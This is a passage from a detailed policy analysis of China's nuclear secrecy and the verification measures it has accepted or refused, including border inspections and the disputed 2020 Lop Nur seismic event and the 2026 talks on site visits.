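Even the size of the recent increase is uncertain. Zhang puts the arsenal at about 290 warheads in 2019, while the Pentagon estimated it in the low 200s a year later. Depending on which figure is right, China's arsenal has doubled or nearly tripled since then. Beijing could resolve the uncertainty by publishing its 2019 total, which would be of little use to an attacker today.

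### Defensive readings of the build-up

China officially replies that it keeps only a minimum force, but it gives no figure. Rust, an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, defends the build-up, which he thinks is meant to strengthen China's ability to retaliate. He also argues that sudden openness would not necessarily be a good sign, because it could mean that China was giving up its defensive posture. A country has reason to show its weapons if it wants to threaten others, but not if it expects to be attacked first and needs to keep them hidden.

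Rust's reading fits China's history of small, concealed forces, but it fits less well with the display of nuclear missiles at the September 2025 parade. If that reading is right, secrecy is also hard to interpret, because a defensive power and one hiding a build-up would both refuse to publish their numbers.

In 2024 the Pentagon attributed China's nuclear build-up to Chinese perceptions of growing long-term competition with the United States, according to *The 2024 DOD China Military Power Report* (Federation of American Scientists, 2024). By 2025 the Pentagon also thought that Beijing increasingly wanted nuclear weapons to discourage other countries from joining a conventional war. It believed China was probably seeking warheads with yields below 10 kilotons, less than that of the Hiroshima bomb, for limited strikes on military targets.

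Such plans would give China a reason to refuse limits even if it had no secret target for the size of its arsenal. A country that wants only to destroy a few cities in retaliation can work out roughly how many warheads it needs. If it also wants to answer limited attacks in kind, the number depends on its rival's weapons and how the rival might use them. Zhao suspects that Chinese leaders are deciding step by step and want to keep their options open.

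### What each explanation predicts

China's official position is compatible with almost any degree of secrecy, because it lets each country decide what to reveal. The other explanations lead to more specific expectations:

| China's behaviour | Need to protect a smaller force | Institutional secrecy | Hidden build-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| It hides tunnels, depots and loaded silos | Expected | Expected | Expected |
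| It withholds old warhead totals and plutonium figures | Not expected | Expected | Partly expected |
| Its own experts did not know about the silos | Not expected | Expected | Expected before 2021 |
| It stopped declaring civilian plutonium | Not expected | Partly expected | Expected |
| It will not declare a halt to fissile production | Partly expected | Not expected | Expected |

The plutonium figures would show how many more warheads China could make, not how many it plans to make, so they are only partial evidence of a hidden build-up. A government worried about the survival of its forces might also refuse to halt production, since that worry alone could lead it to want more warheads.

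The two critical explanations differ most clearly in their predictions. If secrecy serves the build-up, China should become more open once it has the forces it wants, and it might then welcome limits that kept the United States from pulling ahead again. Clarke (2025), an Australian specialist in Chinese security policy, suggests that Beijing may consider arms control with Washington only after reaching at least parity. Zhao finds no evidence in Chinese leaders' statements that they aim for parity. Kristensen and colleagues note that even 1,500 warheads would be less than half the current American stockpile.

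If Zhao is right about the institutions, finishing the build-up would not by itself make China more open, because the army would still control the information and civilian experts would still have little say. But Xi could change the policy quickly, since few people in the system could resist him.

China's record gives each explanation some support. A hidden build-up cannot explain China's secrecy in the 1990s, when it had only about 20 intercontinental missiles and was making little or no new plutonium for weapons. Institutional habit explains that period better, but it is a weaker explanation for why China stopped declaring its civilian plutonium after 2017, because the same institutions had allowed those declarations for years.

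## Which inspections China has accepted

China has let foreign inspectors into hundreds of chemical plants and, for more than two decades, into army units near its northern and western borders. Yet American officials and analysts often say that China has no interest in arms control. Gallagher quotes Elbridge Colby, a Pentagon official in the first Trump administration, who called the Chinese "uninterested in meaningful steps" to reduce nuclear risks, and Richard Weitz of the Hudson Institute, who accused China of "free-riding at the world's expense". This is a harsh description of China's nuclear policy but has some basis, though it would be wrong as a claim about inspection in general.

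### Chemical plants

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which monitors compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, had carried out 701 inspections in China by the end of 2024, according to China's State Council Information Office. That is about 25 a year since the convention took effect in 1997, and the government says it is more than any other country has received. China also has more declared industrial sites than any other member, so the total partly reflects the size of its chemical industry.

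Civilian industrial sites account for 508 of the inspections. The OPCW gives the host a few days' notice before inspecting an ordinary chemical plant. Inspectors then compare the plant's equipment and records with what its government has declared, and look for signs that workers are making banned chemicals. The plant can keep trade secrets out of view.

The government does not break down the other 193 inspections. Many were probably at sites holding chemical weapons that the Japanese army abandoned in China in 1945, because the OPCW checks how China and Japan store and destroy them. Others would have been at China's own former production facilities, which it declared after joining the convention. China has a clear interest in bringing outsiders to the sites with abandoned weapons. By its count, the weapons have poisoned more than 2,000 people since the war, and Japan has missed four deadlines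 for destroying them.

The convention also exposes China to challenge inspections, which are much more intrusive. Any member can demand one at short notice, anywhere in another member's territory, including at a military base. The host can shroud unrelated equipment but can't refuse the visit, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's executive council can stop it. In the test-ban talks, China held out for nearly the opposite rule, that no inspection goes ahead unless that treaty's council votes for it.

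China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, after both those talks and the search of the Yinhe, so neither had turned it against all inspection. But no government is known to have requested a challenge inspection anywhere, so nobody has seen how China would respond to one.

### Civilian nuclear plants

China joined the IAEA in 1984 and signed an inspection agreement with it in 1988. China has now submitted 30 facilities for inspection, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. They include power and research reactors, a uranium enrichment plant and a production line for reactor fuel.

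Submitting a plant makes it eligible for inspection, but the IAEA decides which eligible plants to inspect. In the nuclear-weapon states it has usually chosen a handful, because its budget is tight and its main job is to catch other countries trying to build nuclear weapons. The ministry does not say how many of the 30 plants the agency visits. China also draws up the list and can take plants off it. By contrast, in a country without nuclear weapons, such as Japan, the agency must be able to account for all the nuclear material.

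In March 2002 China became the first of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to bring an additional protocol into force. In most countries such a protocol gives the IAEA more information and wider access. China's version mainly requires it to report its nuclear dealings with countries that have no nuclear weapons, so it helps the agency find secret programmes abroad more than in China.

The types of plant that the ministry lists are all civilian. The list, which may not be complete, leaves out fast-breeder reactors and plants that separate plutonium from used fuel, the civilian plants that matter most to anyone worried about Chinese plutonium. If China submitted its two breeder reactors at Xiapu and the IAEA chose to inspect them, inspectors could check whether the plutonium stayed in civilian use without learning where China keeps its missiles.

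China cooperates with the United States on protecting civilian nuclear material from theft and sabotage. Over ten years the two countries have held more than 300 events through a joint centre in China, with over 12,000 participants from China, the United States and neighbouring countries. The work has continued even though relations between the two governments were often poor during that time.

### Test-ban monitoring stations

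Under the CTBT, China agreed to build 11 stations for the International Monitoring System and a laboratory to analyse radioactive samples. The treaty's organisation in Vienna certifies each station once it meets the technical standards. It certified none in China until December 2016, 20 years after China signed the treaty.

It has now certified six of the 11: the radionuclide stations in Lanzhou, Beijing and Guangzhou, the main seismic stations in Hailar and Lanzhou, and an infrasound station in Kunming, certified in August 2025. In October 2025 certification began for auxiliary seismic stations in Xi'an and Shanghai, which send data only on request. China has built all the uncertified stations except an infrasound station in Beijing, for which it is still choosing a site.

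The certified stations have not always sent data. In 2020 the US State Department accused China of often blocking their transmissions. The treaty's organisation said that all five stations certified by then had stopped transmitting in 2018, while it was negotiating with China over contracts to run them. It said they had resumed in August 2019. China broke no obligation, because the treaty is not in force, and a contract dispute is a plausible reason for the gap. But other governments went without the data for months and had no legal means of restoring it.

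China also helps to prepare for on-site inspections, which nobody can demand until the treaty is in force. It has taken part in negotiating the inspectors' manual, and since 2020 it has been the second-largest contributor to the organisation's budget. The government writes in the white paper that China has "participated in on-site inspections", which must mean exercises. The organisation held large ones in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. Such exercises let Chinese experts learn how to inspect while China admits no inspectors itself.

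### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. China wants to add a legally binding protocol with "an effective verification mechanism". Negotiators worked on such a protocol for years, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories. Chinese officials make similar arguments about nuclear inspection.

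China's support for a protocol commits it to little while there is no text to sign. It has gone somewhat further with the UN Secretary-General's mechanism for investigating the alleged use of chemical or biological weapons, nominating experts and laboratories and hosting several laboratory exercises. But the mechanism's investigators would look into a reported attack, and have no mandate for routine visits to Chinese laboratories.

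### The border agreements of 1996 and 1997

China's agreements with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan are the best evidence that its army can tolerate foreign inspectors. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, and both countries kept large forces there afterwards. They began talks on reducing those forces in November 1989, according to FAS's *Mutual Reduction of Military Forces in the Border Areas*. After the Soviet Union broke up, the four successor states continued the talks as one side, with China as the other.

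The five presidents signed an agreement on military confidence-building in Shanghai on 26 April 1996 (full text in the United Nations' *Letter dated 13 May 1996 from the representatives of China, Kazakstan, Kyrgyzstan*, 1996). The agreement covers a zone reaching 100 kilometres from the border on each side. By 15 December each year, each side tells the other how many troops and major weapons it will have in the zone on 1 January. Both must keep the figures secret, even if the agreement ends.

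The agreement also limits exercises in the zone to 40,000 people along the eastern part of the Russian-Chinese border and to 4,000 people or 50 tanks further west. A side that holds an exercise with 35,000 or more people must invite the other side to send up to six observers. Under these limits, only exercises in the east can be large enough to require observers.

Under the 1996 agreement, a side that suspects a violation can ask for an explanation, and the other must reply within seven days. Nobody has a right to inspect, and a visit to the place in question happens only if the host offers one "at its own discretion".

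That right came with a second agreement, which the same five countries signed in Moscow on 24 April 1997. The text and its protocols, in zakonpravo.kz's *The ratification of the agreement between the Republic of Kazakhstan*, from a Kazakh legal website, set the same ceilings for China as for the other four countries together:

| Forces within 100 km of the border | Ceiling for each side | Of which in the eastern section |
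|---|---|---|
| Ground, air and air-defence personnel | 130,400 | 119,400 |
| Border troops | 55,000 | 38,500 |
| Tanks | 3,900 | 3,810 |
| Armoured vehicles | 5,890 | 5,670 |
| Artillery pieces | 4,540 | 4,510 |
| Tactical missile launchers | 96 | 96 |
| Combat aircraft | 290 | 290 |
| Combat helicopters | 434 | 434 |

The eastern section is the long stretch of Russian-Chinese border east of Mongolia. Each side may inspect the other twice a year in each section, down from three times a year while the reductions were under way. A team has up to seven members and must give at least ten days' notice. It may bring binoculars, tape measures, cameras and laptops.

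When inspectors reach a base, the host gives them a diagram of the site and explains any difference between the weapons there and the figures it supplied earlier. The inspectors then have up to 24 hours to look around and count. They can also ask to see an area of up to 16 square kilometres outside the declared bases if the answer to a question they raised about compliance did not settle it.

The host can close off sensitive points and cover sensitive equipment. Inspectors may not enter a room through a doorway less than two metres wide, and the host can refuse to open containers smaller than two metres. These limits suit an agreement on tanks and artillery, which are too large for narrow doorways. Inspectors could not count nuclear warheads under these rules, because a warhead is small enough to fit through such a doorway.

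Russia kept the areas around Khabarovsk and Vladivostok, two of its main Far Eastern cities, both close to the border, entirely out of inspection. The agreement exempts no such area in China, so the Chinese army opened its whole border zone to inspection, apart from sensitive points.

The agreement covers ground forces, air forces, air-defence aviation and border troops. It limits launchers for tactical missiles, with ranges of up to 500 kilometres, but does not cover strategic missile forces, so neither country opened its nuclear deterrent to inspection.

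The agreements led to more than 140 inspections and more than 30 meetings in their first two decades, according to Xinhua's *China completes border disarmament inspections with four countries* (2017), which cites the Chinese army's newspaper. That is about seven inspections a year, close to the eight the quotas allow now that the reductions are complete. In August 2017, for example, China and a joint team from the other four countries inspected each other's border forces.

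The 1997 agreement has outlasted its original term, which ran to the end of 2020, because it renews automatically every five years unless one side objects. The group that oversees both agreements held its 45th session in Beijing in December 2023 (Khovar, *Tajikistan and China Chair the 45th Session of the Joint Control Group*, 2023). A later meeting in Kyrgyzstan dealt with the inspection schedule for 2025 (Central Asian Light, *China and 4 Neigboring Countries Reaffirm Military Trust at Border Security Meeting*). The Chinese foreign minister congratulated the group in April 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Wang Yi Sends Congratulatory Letter on the 30th Anniversary*, 2026).

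All these reports of success come from the governments involved. China and Russia both say forces in the zone are below the ceilings, but they keep the figures secret, so outsiders cannot check. The agreement also required fairly little. FAS describes a planned cut of 15 per cent in Russian forces near the border. Russia has since sent many of its eastern troops to fight in Ukraine. Ten days' notice would give a host time to move tanks out of a base before the inspectors arrived. Even so, the Chinese army has hosted officers from a much larger nuclear power, year after year, at bases it had to declare.

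Gallagher notes that China made concessions in border talks with neighbours that seemed comfortable with the status quo, but took a harder line with India and other countries it saw as wanting to change it. China and India signed an agreement on military confidence-building in November 1996. It provided for limits on troops near their disputed border, but the two countries never agreed on the numbers or on where the line between them runs, and neither has a right to inspect the other's forces.

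### Launch notices and visits

China and Russia signed an agreement in 2009 to notify each other when they launch ballistic missiles or space rockets, and in December 2020 they extended it for ten years. An earlier agreement between them includes safeguards against accidental missile launches and bans lasers that can damage eyesight.

American officials have also proposed a standing arrangement for notifying each other of missile launches, but China has not agreed to one. It notified Washington before its Pacific missile test of September 2024, though no agreement required it to. Such a notice keeps anyone from mistaking a test for an attack, and it reveals very little because American early-warning satellites would detect the launch anyway.

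In March 2026 China gave foreign diplomats a tour of the unfinished 816 plant in Chongqing, but this revealed even less, because the site has been open to tourists since 2010. Chinese officials also informally suggested to the United States in 2026 that the two countries visit each other's nuclear sites, according to a CNN report relayed by the Chinese news site Guancha in *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026). The two countries have not yet reached an agreement.

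### Comparing what China accepted and refused

| Measure | Other party | What it opens | Reciprocal? | Treaty duty? | China's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical inspections | OPCW | Mostly civilian plants | Yes | Yes | Accepted |
| Inspection of submitted nuclear plants | IAEA | Civilian plants | No | Only for plants China submits | Accepted |
| Test-ban monitoring stations | CTBT organisation | Sensor data | Yes | Not until the treaty is in force | Accepted, with a gap in 2018–19 |
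| Border inspections | Russia and three Central Asian states | Army and air force bases | Yes | Yes | Accepted |
| Launch notices | Russia | Missile tests | Yes | Yes | Accepted |
| Standing agreement on launch notices | United States | Missile tests | Yes | Yes | Not accepted |
| Annual figures for civilian plutonium | IAEA | Civilian stocks | Yes | No | Stopped after 2017 |
| Declared halt to making fissile material for weapons | Other nuclear powers | Weapons production | Yes | No | Refused |
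| Publishing the warhead total | The public | Nuclear forces | No | No | Refused |
| Negotiated limits with inspection | United States and Russia | Nuclear forces | Yes | Yes | Refused |

Whether a measure is multilateral makes little difference to whether China accepts it. China accepts inspectors from international bodies and, on its borders, officers from neighbouring armies. Reciprocity doesn't explain which measures it accepts either, since China has opened nuclear plants without getting to inspect anyone else's, and has refused several measures that would bind other countries equally.

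The legal form of an agreement matters somewhat more. Gallagher writes that China may accept verification in a legally binding agreement that it would reject as a stand-alone transparency measure. The border agreements fit this well, because the Chinese army gives Russia confidential troop figures every year under a treaty. But the offer of a binding treaty has not brought China into talks on nuclear limits.

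In most of the table, China accepts checks at civilian sites and refuses them at military ones. The two exceptions are the border inspections, which it accepts at military bases, and the plutonium figures, which it stopped publishing even though they covered civilian material.

China has agreed to give notice of launches to Russia but not to the United States, so its relations with the other party clearly matter for this kind of agreement. They matter less when an international body does the inspecting, since China accepts inspections by the OPCW and the IAEA even though the United States belongs to both. China has not opened its nuclear forces to Russian inspectors despite its partnership with Russia, although there is no sign that Russia has asked.

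None of the measures China accepted reveals much about where its nuclear weapons are, how many it has, or how many more it could make. This is what best distinguishes them from the measures it refused. The distinction partly restates the puzzle, but it still counts against some of the explanations. The border inspections would be hard to explain if secrecy were simply a habit of the Chinese army. The argument about unequal intelligence also looks weaker, because China let Russian inspectors in during the 1990s even though Russia had inherited much better spy satellites. However, China had less to lose from those inspections, since what an inspector learned about tanks could not put its nuclear deterrent at risk.

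The border agreements support China's official case more than critics usually acknowledge. China accepted limits and inspection when both sides had the same ceilings and both already had large forces in the zone. Nuclear arsenals are far less equal, so the same kind of agreement would be much harder to reach.

The need to protect a smaller nuclear force fits the record best. A tank division is still useful in a border war after the enemy has counted its tanks, but a hidden missile loses much of its protection once an enemy knows where it is. That would explain why China opened its border garrisons to inspection and left strategic missiles out of the agreement. It does not explain China's silence on civilian plutonium or its refusal to declare a halt to production for weapons. The wish to keep open the option of a larger arsenal better explains both.

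## The dispute over Lop Nur and the 2026 talks on site visits

The United States accuses China of setting off a small nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nur, its test site in the Xinjiang desert. China denies it. Because the CTBT is not in force, no government can send inspectors to check. In 2026 American and Chinese officials discussed the accusation in private and, by one account, talked about visiting each other's nuclear laboratories and test sites.

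### The charge and the denial

On 6 February 2026, at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, US undersecretary of state for arms control Thomas DiNanno accused China of muffling nuclear test explosions to hide them from seismometers and of preparing for tests with yields equal to hundreds of tons of TNT. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the CTBT. In 2019 the State Department had said only that China "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018".

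Later in February, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a monitoring station in Kazakhstan had recorded a tremor of magnitude 2.75 at 09:18 Greenwich Mean Time. Yeaw called it a "probable explosion" after comparing it with past explosions and earthquakes, according to Newsday. He added that the signal pointed to a single blast, whereas mines usually fire many charges in quick succession. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (Rombach, 2026), a paper for the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, reports that the State Department puts the yield at about 10 tons. The Hiroshima bomb was about 1,500 times as powerful.

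NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that Yeaw would not say whether the United States had other intelligence. Outsiders can judge only the seismic evidence. Zhao told NPR that he took the claim seriously. He thought that secret intelligence might support it and that it fitted the years of activity at Lop Nur.

China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. The suspicion has some basis, because Donald Trump announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned this just before he turned to China. The US energy secretary has since said that the American tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

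Rombach argues that the United States would lose most from a return to testing, because it has already conducted 1,054 tests and China only 45. But China also has a motive to cheat, because its fewer tests have left it with less data for checking its computer models of warheads. Rombach also treats Beijing's failure to explain the tremor convincingly as evidence against it. That evidence is weak, because an innocent government might not know what caused a magnitude 2.75 tremor in a desert.

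### What the seismometers recorded

Robert Floyd, head of the CTBT's organisation in Vienna, responded on the day of DiNanno's speech. He said the International Monitoring System had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion on 22 June 2020, according to the Japan Institute of International Affairs' *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026). In an interview published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, said Floyd's statement refuted the American charge.

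Floyd (2026) made clear on 17 February that the organisation had not refuted the claim. Its network had recorded "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart". The network can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tons or more, but these events were far below that level, so the organisation could not confidently assess what caused them.

NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, also found a small signal from the Lop Nur region at 09:18. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions and produces mostly compressional waves, which squeeze and stretch the ground along their path. An earthquake, in which rock slips along a fault, usually produces strong shear waves, which shake the ground from side to side. NORSAR found strong compressional waves and weak shear waves, which fits an explosion. But an earthquake can produce the same pattern in some directions, so the two are harder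 to tell apart when only one good station has recorded the signal. Liang reports that NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

Seismologists can distinguish earthquakes from explosions much better when the events are larger. In February 2022 an earthquake of magnitude 4.8 struck near the test site. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, compared its waves at several stations in central Asia with older recordings, and found that they looked more like those from earlier earthquakes than those from China's nuclear tests. The ten tests China carried out at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5, according to RCTWG (2026), a tsunami education group in California. Ground motion increases tenfold with each unit of magnitude, so even the smallest of those tests shook the ground about 140 times as much as the 2020 event.

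Small tremors are also common in the area. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the network's data again for 21 to 23 June, covering a region about the size of France. He used a computer to look for weaker signals with the same shape as recordings of 76 known events. The search found 30 events, while the organisation's own reviewed list had only one, which was too strong to be the alleged test. Twenty fell between 06:00 and 15:00 GMT, compared with about 11 if they had been spread evenly over the day. Kitov thinks most came from mining and other industry.

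The disputed signal at 09:18 also falls within those hours, although a nuclear test crew might well work by day too. Kitov does not say whether the signal was among his 30 events, and no analyst has reviewed those events. His results mainly show that about ten small events a day in this region are missing from the routine lists, so one more needs no unusual explanation.

The location is uncertain too. Rombach places the event beneath the test site. But Floyd's coordinates for the two tremors are more than 100 kilometres from the site's northern edge, according to Rusten (2026), in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*.

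Rombach reads the second tremor as the collapse of an underground cavity after the blast. *Can it Be An Earthquake?*, Law in Action's reprint of a Science article, mentions this possibility but adds that paired tremors can also be ordinary earthquakes. If a cavity had collapsed, both tremors would have come from the same place. Floyd's two points are about 59 kilometres apart, but this doesn't rule out a collapse, because the station in Kazakhstan is more than 720 kilometres away, and at that distance a five-degree error in a signal's direction moves its apparent source by about 60 kilometres.

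### How a cavity muffles an explosion

The American accusation depends on a technique called decoupling. If a bomb explodes in contact with rock, it crushes the rock and sends out a strong seismic wave. In a large cavity, the hot gas spreads out before it reaches the walls, so less of the energy enters the ground.

Kitov estimates that hiding a 1,000-ton explosion would take a cavity about 20 metres in radius. The volume needed is roughly proportional to the yield, so a 300-ton explosion would need one about 13 metres in radius. To dig the smaller cavity, workers would have to remove some 10,000 cubic metres of rock, enough to fill four Olympic swimming pools.

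The table shows how large an explosion could be and still produce a signal that looks like one from a 10-ton explosion. The figures for tunnels come from chemical explosions that Kitov cites. The other figures and the military uses come from a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences that Liang summarises.

| Where the explosion takes place | Reduction in apparent yield | True yield | What such a test could help with |
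|---|---|---|---|
| In contact with rock | None | 10 tons | Safety tests and simple low-yield weapons |
| In a long cavity like a tunnel | 5 to 10 times | 50 to 100 tons | Safety tests and simple low-yield weapons |
| In a cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 times | 200 to 400 tons | Better warhead designs and compact weapons |
| In a cavity in salt | Up to 70 times | Up to 700 tons | Better warhead designs and compact weapons |

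China's past tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock, so the salt figure probably does not apply. A test in hard rock can also be harder to hide because radioactive gas can seep out through cracks. The evidence the United States has made public is seismic and includes no report of such gas.

American scientists are still studying how well decoupling works. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, set off chemical explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the blast took place in a tunnel and imitated a decoupled nuclear explosion.

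Rodgers and Bermudez found in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* that satellite images of the site neither support nor disprove the charge. Rombach describes tunnels, boreholes, roads and explosives stores built there between 2020 and 2024, but notes similar work at the American and Russian test sites.

### Where the test ban begins

The CTBT sets no minimum yield for the explosions it bans. The five recognised nuclear powers agree that it bans any explosion with a self-sustaining, or supercritical, chain reaction. In a chain reaction, each atom that splits releases neutrons that can split others. If every 100 splits cause 99 more, the reaction is subcritical and dies out, but if they cause 101, it is supercritical and grows until the material blows apart.

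The ban therefore allows experiments in which conventional explosives compress plutonium without making it supercritical. The United States has conducted 34 of these since its moratorium began in 1992. Rombach puts the fission energy released in such an experiment at about 0.1 milligrams of TNT. A slightly supercritical experiment would be illegal, but it might release less energy than the conventional explosives around the plutonium, so analysts using a distant seismometer could not distinguish it from a legal one.

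The 2020 event was far too large for this to be the main difficulty. China broke the ban if a nuclear reaction released energy equal to 10 tons of TNT, but not if the tremor was an earthquake or a conventional explosion. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish research institute PISM, warns that analysts could mistake a conventional blast or a permitted experiment for a nuclear test.

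Rombach argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tons would be unusually high for a permitted experiment and therefore strongly suggests a nuclear explosion. But he gets this figure by assuming the event was a decoupled test. Without that assumption, the yield is about 10 tons, which conventional explosives could produce. The seismic evidence justifies asking China for an explanation, but the public record doesn't show that it carried out a nuclear test.

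### From accusation to talks

On 1 May, at the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference, France, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed talks among the five recognised nuclear powers on monitoring tests "of any yield". In 2005, non-governmental experts had already suggested confidence-building measures at test sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), and the head of the US nuclear security agency made a similar proposal in 2023. The Biden administration also invited observers from the other four powers to the Nevada test site, but China and Russia declined.

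On 24 September, the day Xi Jinping visited the White House, The Wall Street Journal reported that American officials had been holding private talks with China about its nuclear build-up and the alleged test. *Trump-Xi Jinping, the nuclear dossier emerges* (Williams, 2026), a second-hand account of the Journal's story, reports that the talks took place around international meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca.

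On 6 October, CNN reported that China had suggested reciprocal visits. A source told CNN that the two sides had discussed American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). The Russian state news agency Sputnik reported that the Americans were also willing to discuss visits to test sites, but that Trump and Xi had not talked about visits in September. Guancha reported that most of these contacts took place around P5 meetings.

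The five powers met again in New York that week, and none has publicly described what they discussed. On 8 October, at a public event during the UN disarmament committee's session, Yeaw repeated the charge against China. The American mission's announcement of the event called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that several diplomats found Yeaw's presentation "confrontational".

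Yeaw is right that distant sensors cannot verify a ban on nuclear explosions of any size. But the CTBT also provides for on-site inspections, which are unavailable partly because the United States and China have not ratified the treaty. In October 2025 China voted for a UN resolution supporting the treaty, and the United States was the only country to vote against the resolution.

On 9 October senior Chinese officials told the Arms Control Association that they had not proposed reciprocal visits. Both accounts rely on unnamed people, and they conflict less than they seem to. The officials denied only that they had proposed visits, so the two sides may still have discussed them. A Chinese official may also have mentioned the idea informally, without authority to offer it. That would be unsurprising if, as Zhao argues, the military controls nuclear information and diplomats have little say.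 The two sentences on nuclear weapons in November's Shenzhen declaration mention neither tests nor visits.

### The experiments of 1988 and the exchanges of the 1990s

American and Soviet scientists visited each other's test sites during a similar dispute. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but American accusations of Soviet cheating helped delay its approval in the Senate, as Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recalls. Geology was part of the problem. Seismic waves travelled more efficiently from the main Soviet site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, than from Nevada, so an explosion there looked larger on distant seismometers than one of the same size in Nevada.

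In August 1988 Soviet scientists took their instruments to Nevada to measure an American nuclear test, and in September American scientists did the same at Semipalatinsk. The Americans preferred to measure the yield with a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and instruments recorded how fast it shortened, from which the yield could be calculated. Both sides could compare the result with readings from distant stations. They agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty took effect that year.

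The scientists in 1988 were measuring new explosions that both governments had announced, not investigating an old one that the host denied. The two sides today could still copy part of the method without a nuclear test. If China announced a chemical explosion of known size at Lop Nur and let foreigners measure it nearby, seismologists could calibrate the distant stations for the local rock. That would help them estimate the size of the 2020 event but not determine whether it was nuclear.

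American weapons scientists have also been to Lop Nur. Danny Stillman, who ran the intelligence division at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, toured Chinese nuclear weapons facilities, including the test base, at China's invitation in 1990. From the mid-1990s, three American weapons laboratories held regular exchanges with their Chinese counterpart, the China Academy of Engineering Physics. They worked on protecting nuclear material and verifying a test ban, and in 1998 they gave a joint demonstration of nuclear safeguards in Beijing.

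American fears of espionage were the main reason the exchanges ended. In May 1999 a House of Representatives committee led by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen information on American warheads. Los Alamos had already dismissed a scientist, Wen Ho Lee, on suspicion of spying. He later pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secret information, and prosecutors dropped the other 58 charges. China also suspended arms control talks that May, after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade.

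New laboratory visits could fail for the same reason, and this time China may be the more suspicious side. In July 2026 the family and supporters of Youlin Chen, an American seismologist born in China, said that China had held him for nearly two years and planned to try him for spying, according to AsiaOne's *China detains US seismologist who has studied North Korean nuclear tests* (2026). Chen had published American-funded research on detecting North Korean nuclear tests. A visit to Lop Nur would need specialists like him, and his case gives them good reason to hesitate before travelling to China.

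### What a visit could show about 2020

A tour of laboratories would show nothing about an explosion in the desert six years earlier. A visit to Lop Nur might show something, but the most useful traces are gone, because radioactive xenon disappears within weeks and radioactive argon has a half-life of only 35 days.

A nuclear explosion also leaves longer-lasting traces, such as caesium-137, about 86 per cent of which would remain today. Inspectors could look for it by drilling into the right cavity and taking samples. They would also have to show that it did not come from China's earlier tests, which they could do in principle by comparing materials that decay at different rates. Like an explosion, a subcritical experiment can leave plutonium behind, but it leaves only tiny amounts of fission products such as caesium-137.

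Finding the right place to inspect would be hard, because China could show visitors every tunnel at its known test site without taking them near either of the points Floyd gave. The two points are also too far apart for a single CTBT inspection, which can't cover an area more than 50 kilometres across.

Finding fresh fission products in a tunnel would come close to proving the American charge. Finding none would not clear China, because the Americans could say that the visitors had inspected the wrong tunnel. China therefore has little reason to agree to a visit if it is innocent, and even less if it is guilty. It could reduce the problem by asking Washington to name the exact place beforehand, but the answer might reveal secret American intelligence.

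### What sensors near the site would add

Instruments left near Lop Nur would make future disputes easier to settle, though they could not provide data on past events. Seismic waves weaken as they spread, so a seismometer 50 kilometres from an explosion would record a signal roughly 15 times as strong as one 750 kilometres away, even before allowing for absorption by the rock. Several instruments around the site could also locate a tremor much more precisely and record its shear waves from different directions, so seismologists would be less likely to mistake an earthquake for an explosion.

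Existing stations can do better at places where China has tested before. Liang cites a 2020 report by two specialists at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, who wrote that recordings of old tests may help the network detect new ones of a few tons or less. But Kitov says the old and new explosions must be no more than several kilometres apart when the station is in the region, so the method would be much less useful for a tremor 100 kilometres from the old tunnels.

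Even a nearby seismometer cannot tell a nuclear explosion from a chemical one of the same size. Rusten therefore proposes placing neutron detectors close to experiments, where they could show whether a self-sustaining chain reaction had taken place. American laboratories have studied how to use such detectors at an underground laboratory in Nevada. The detectors would check only the experiments beside them, so a government could cheat by working in another tunnel, though it would have to rely on the seismometers missing the blast.

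Yeaw says China has refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its Nevada site. This fits China's objection to extra stations near Lop Nur during the test-ban talks. A seismometer at a test site would not help anyone find a missile, so the need to hide a smaller force does not explain the refusal. China could more reasonably object to neutron detectors, since their readings might reveal something about how its warheads work. It could also ask why it should accept more monitoring while Washington talks of resuming tests. But if China wants to keep the option of testing new warheads in secret, it has a simpler reason to refuse.

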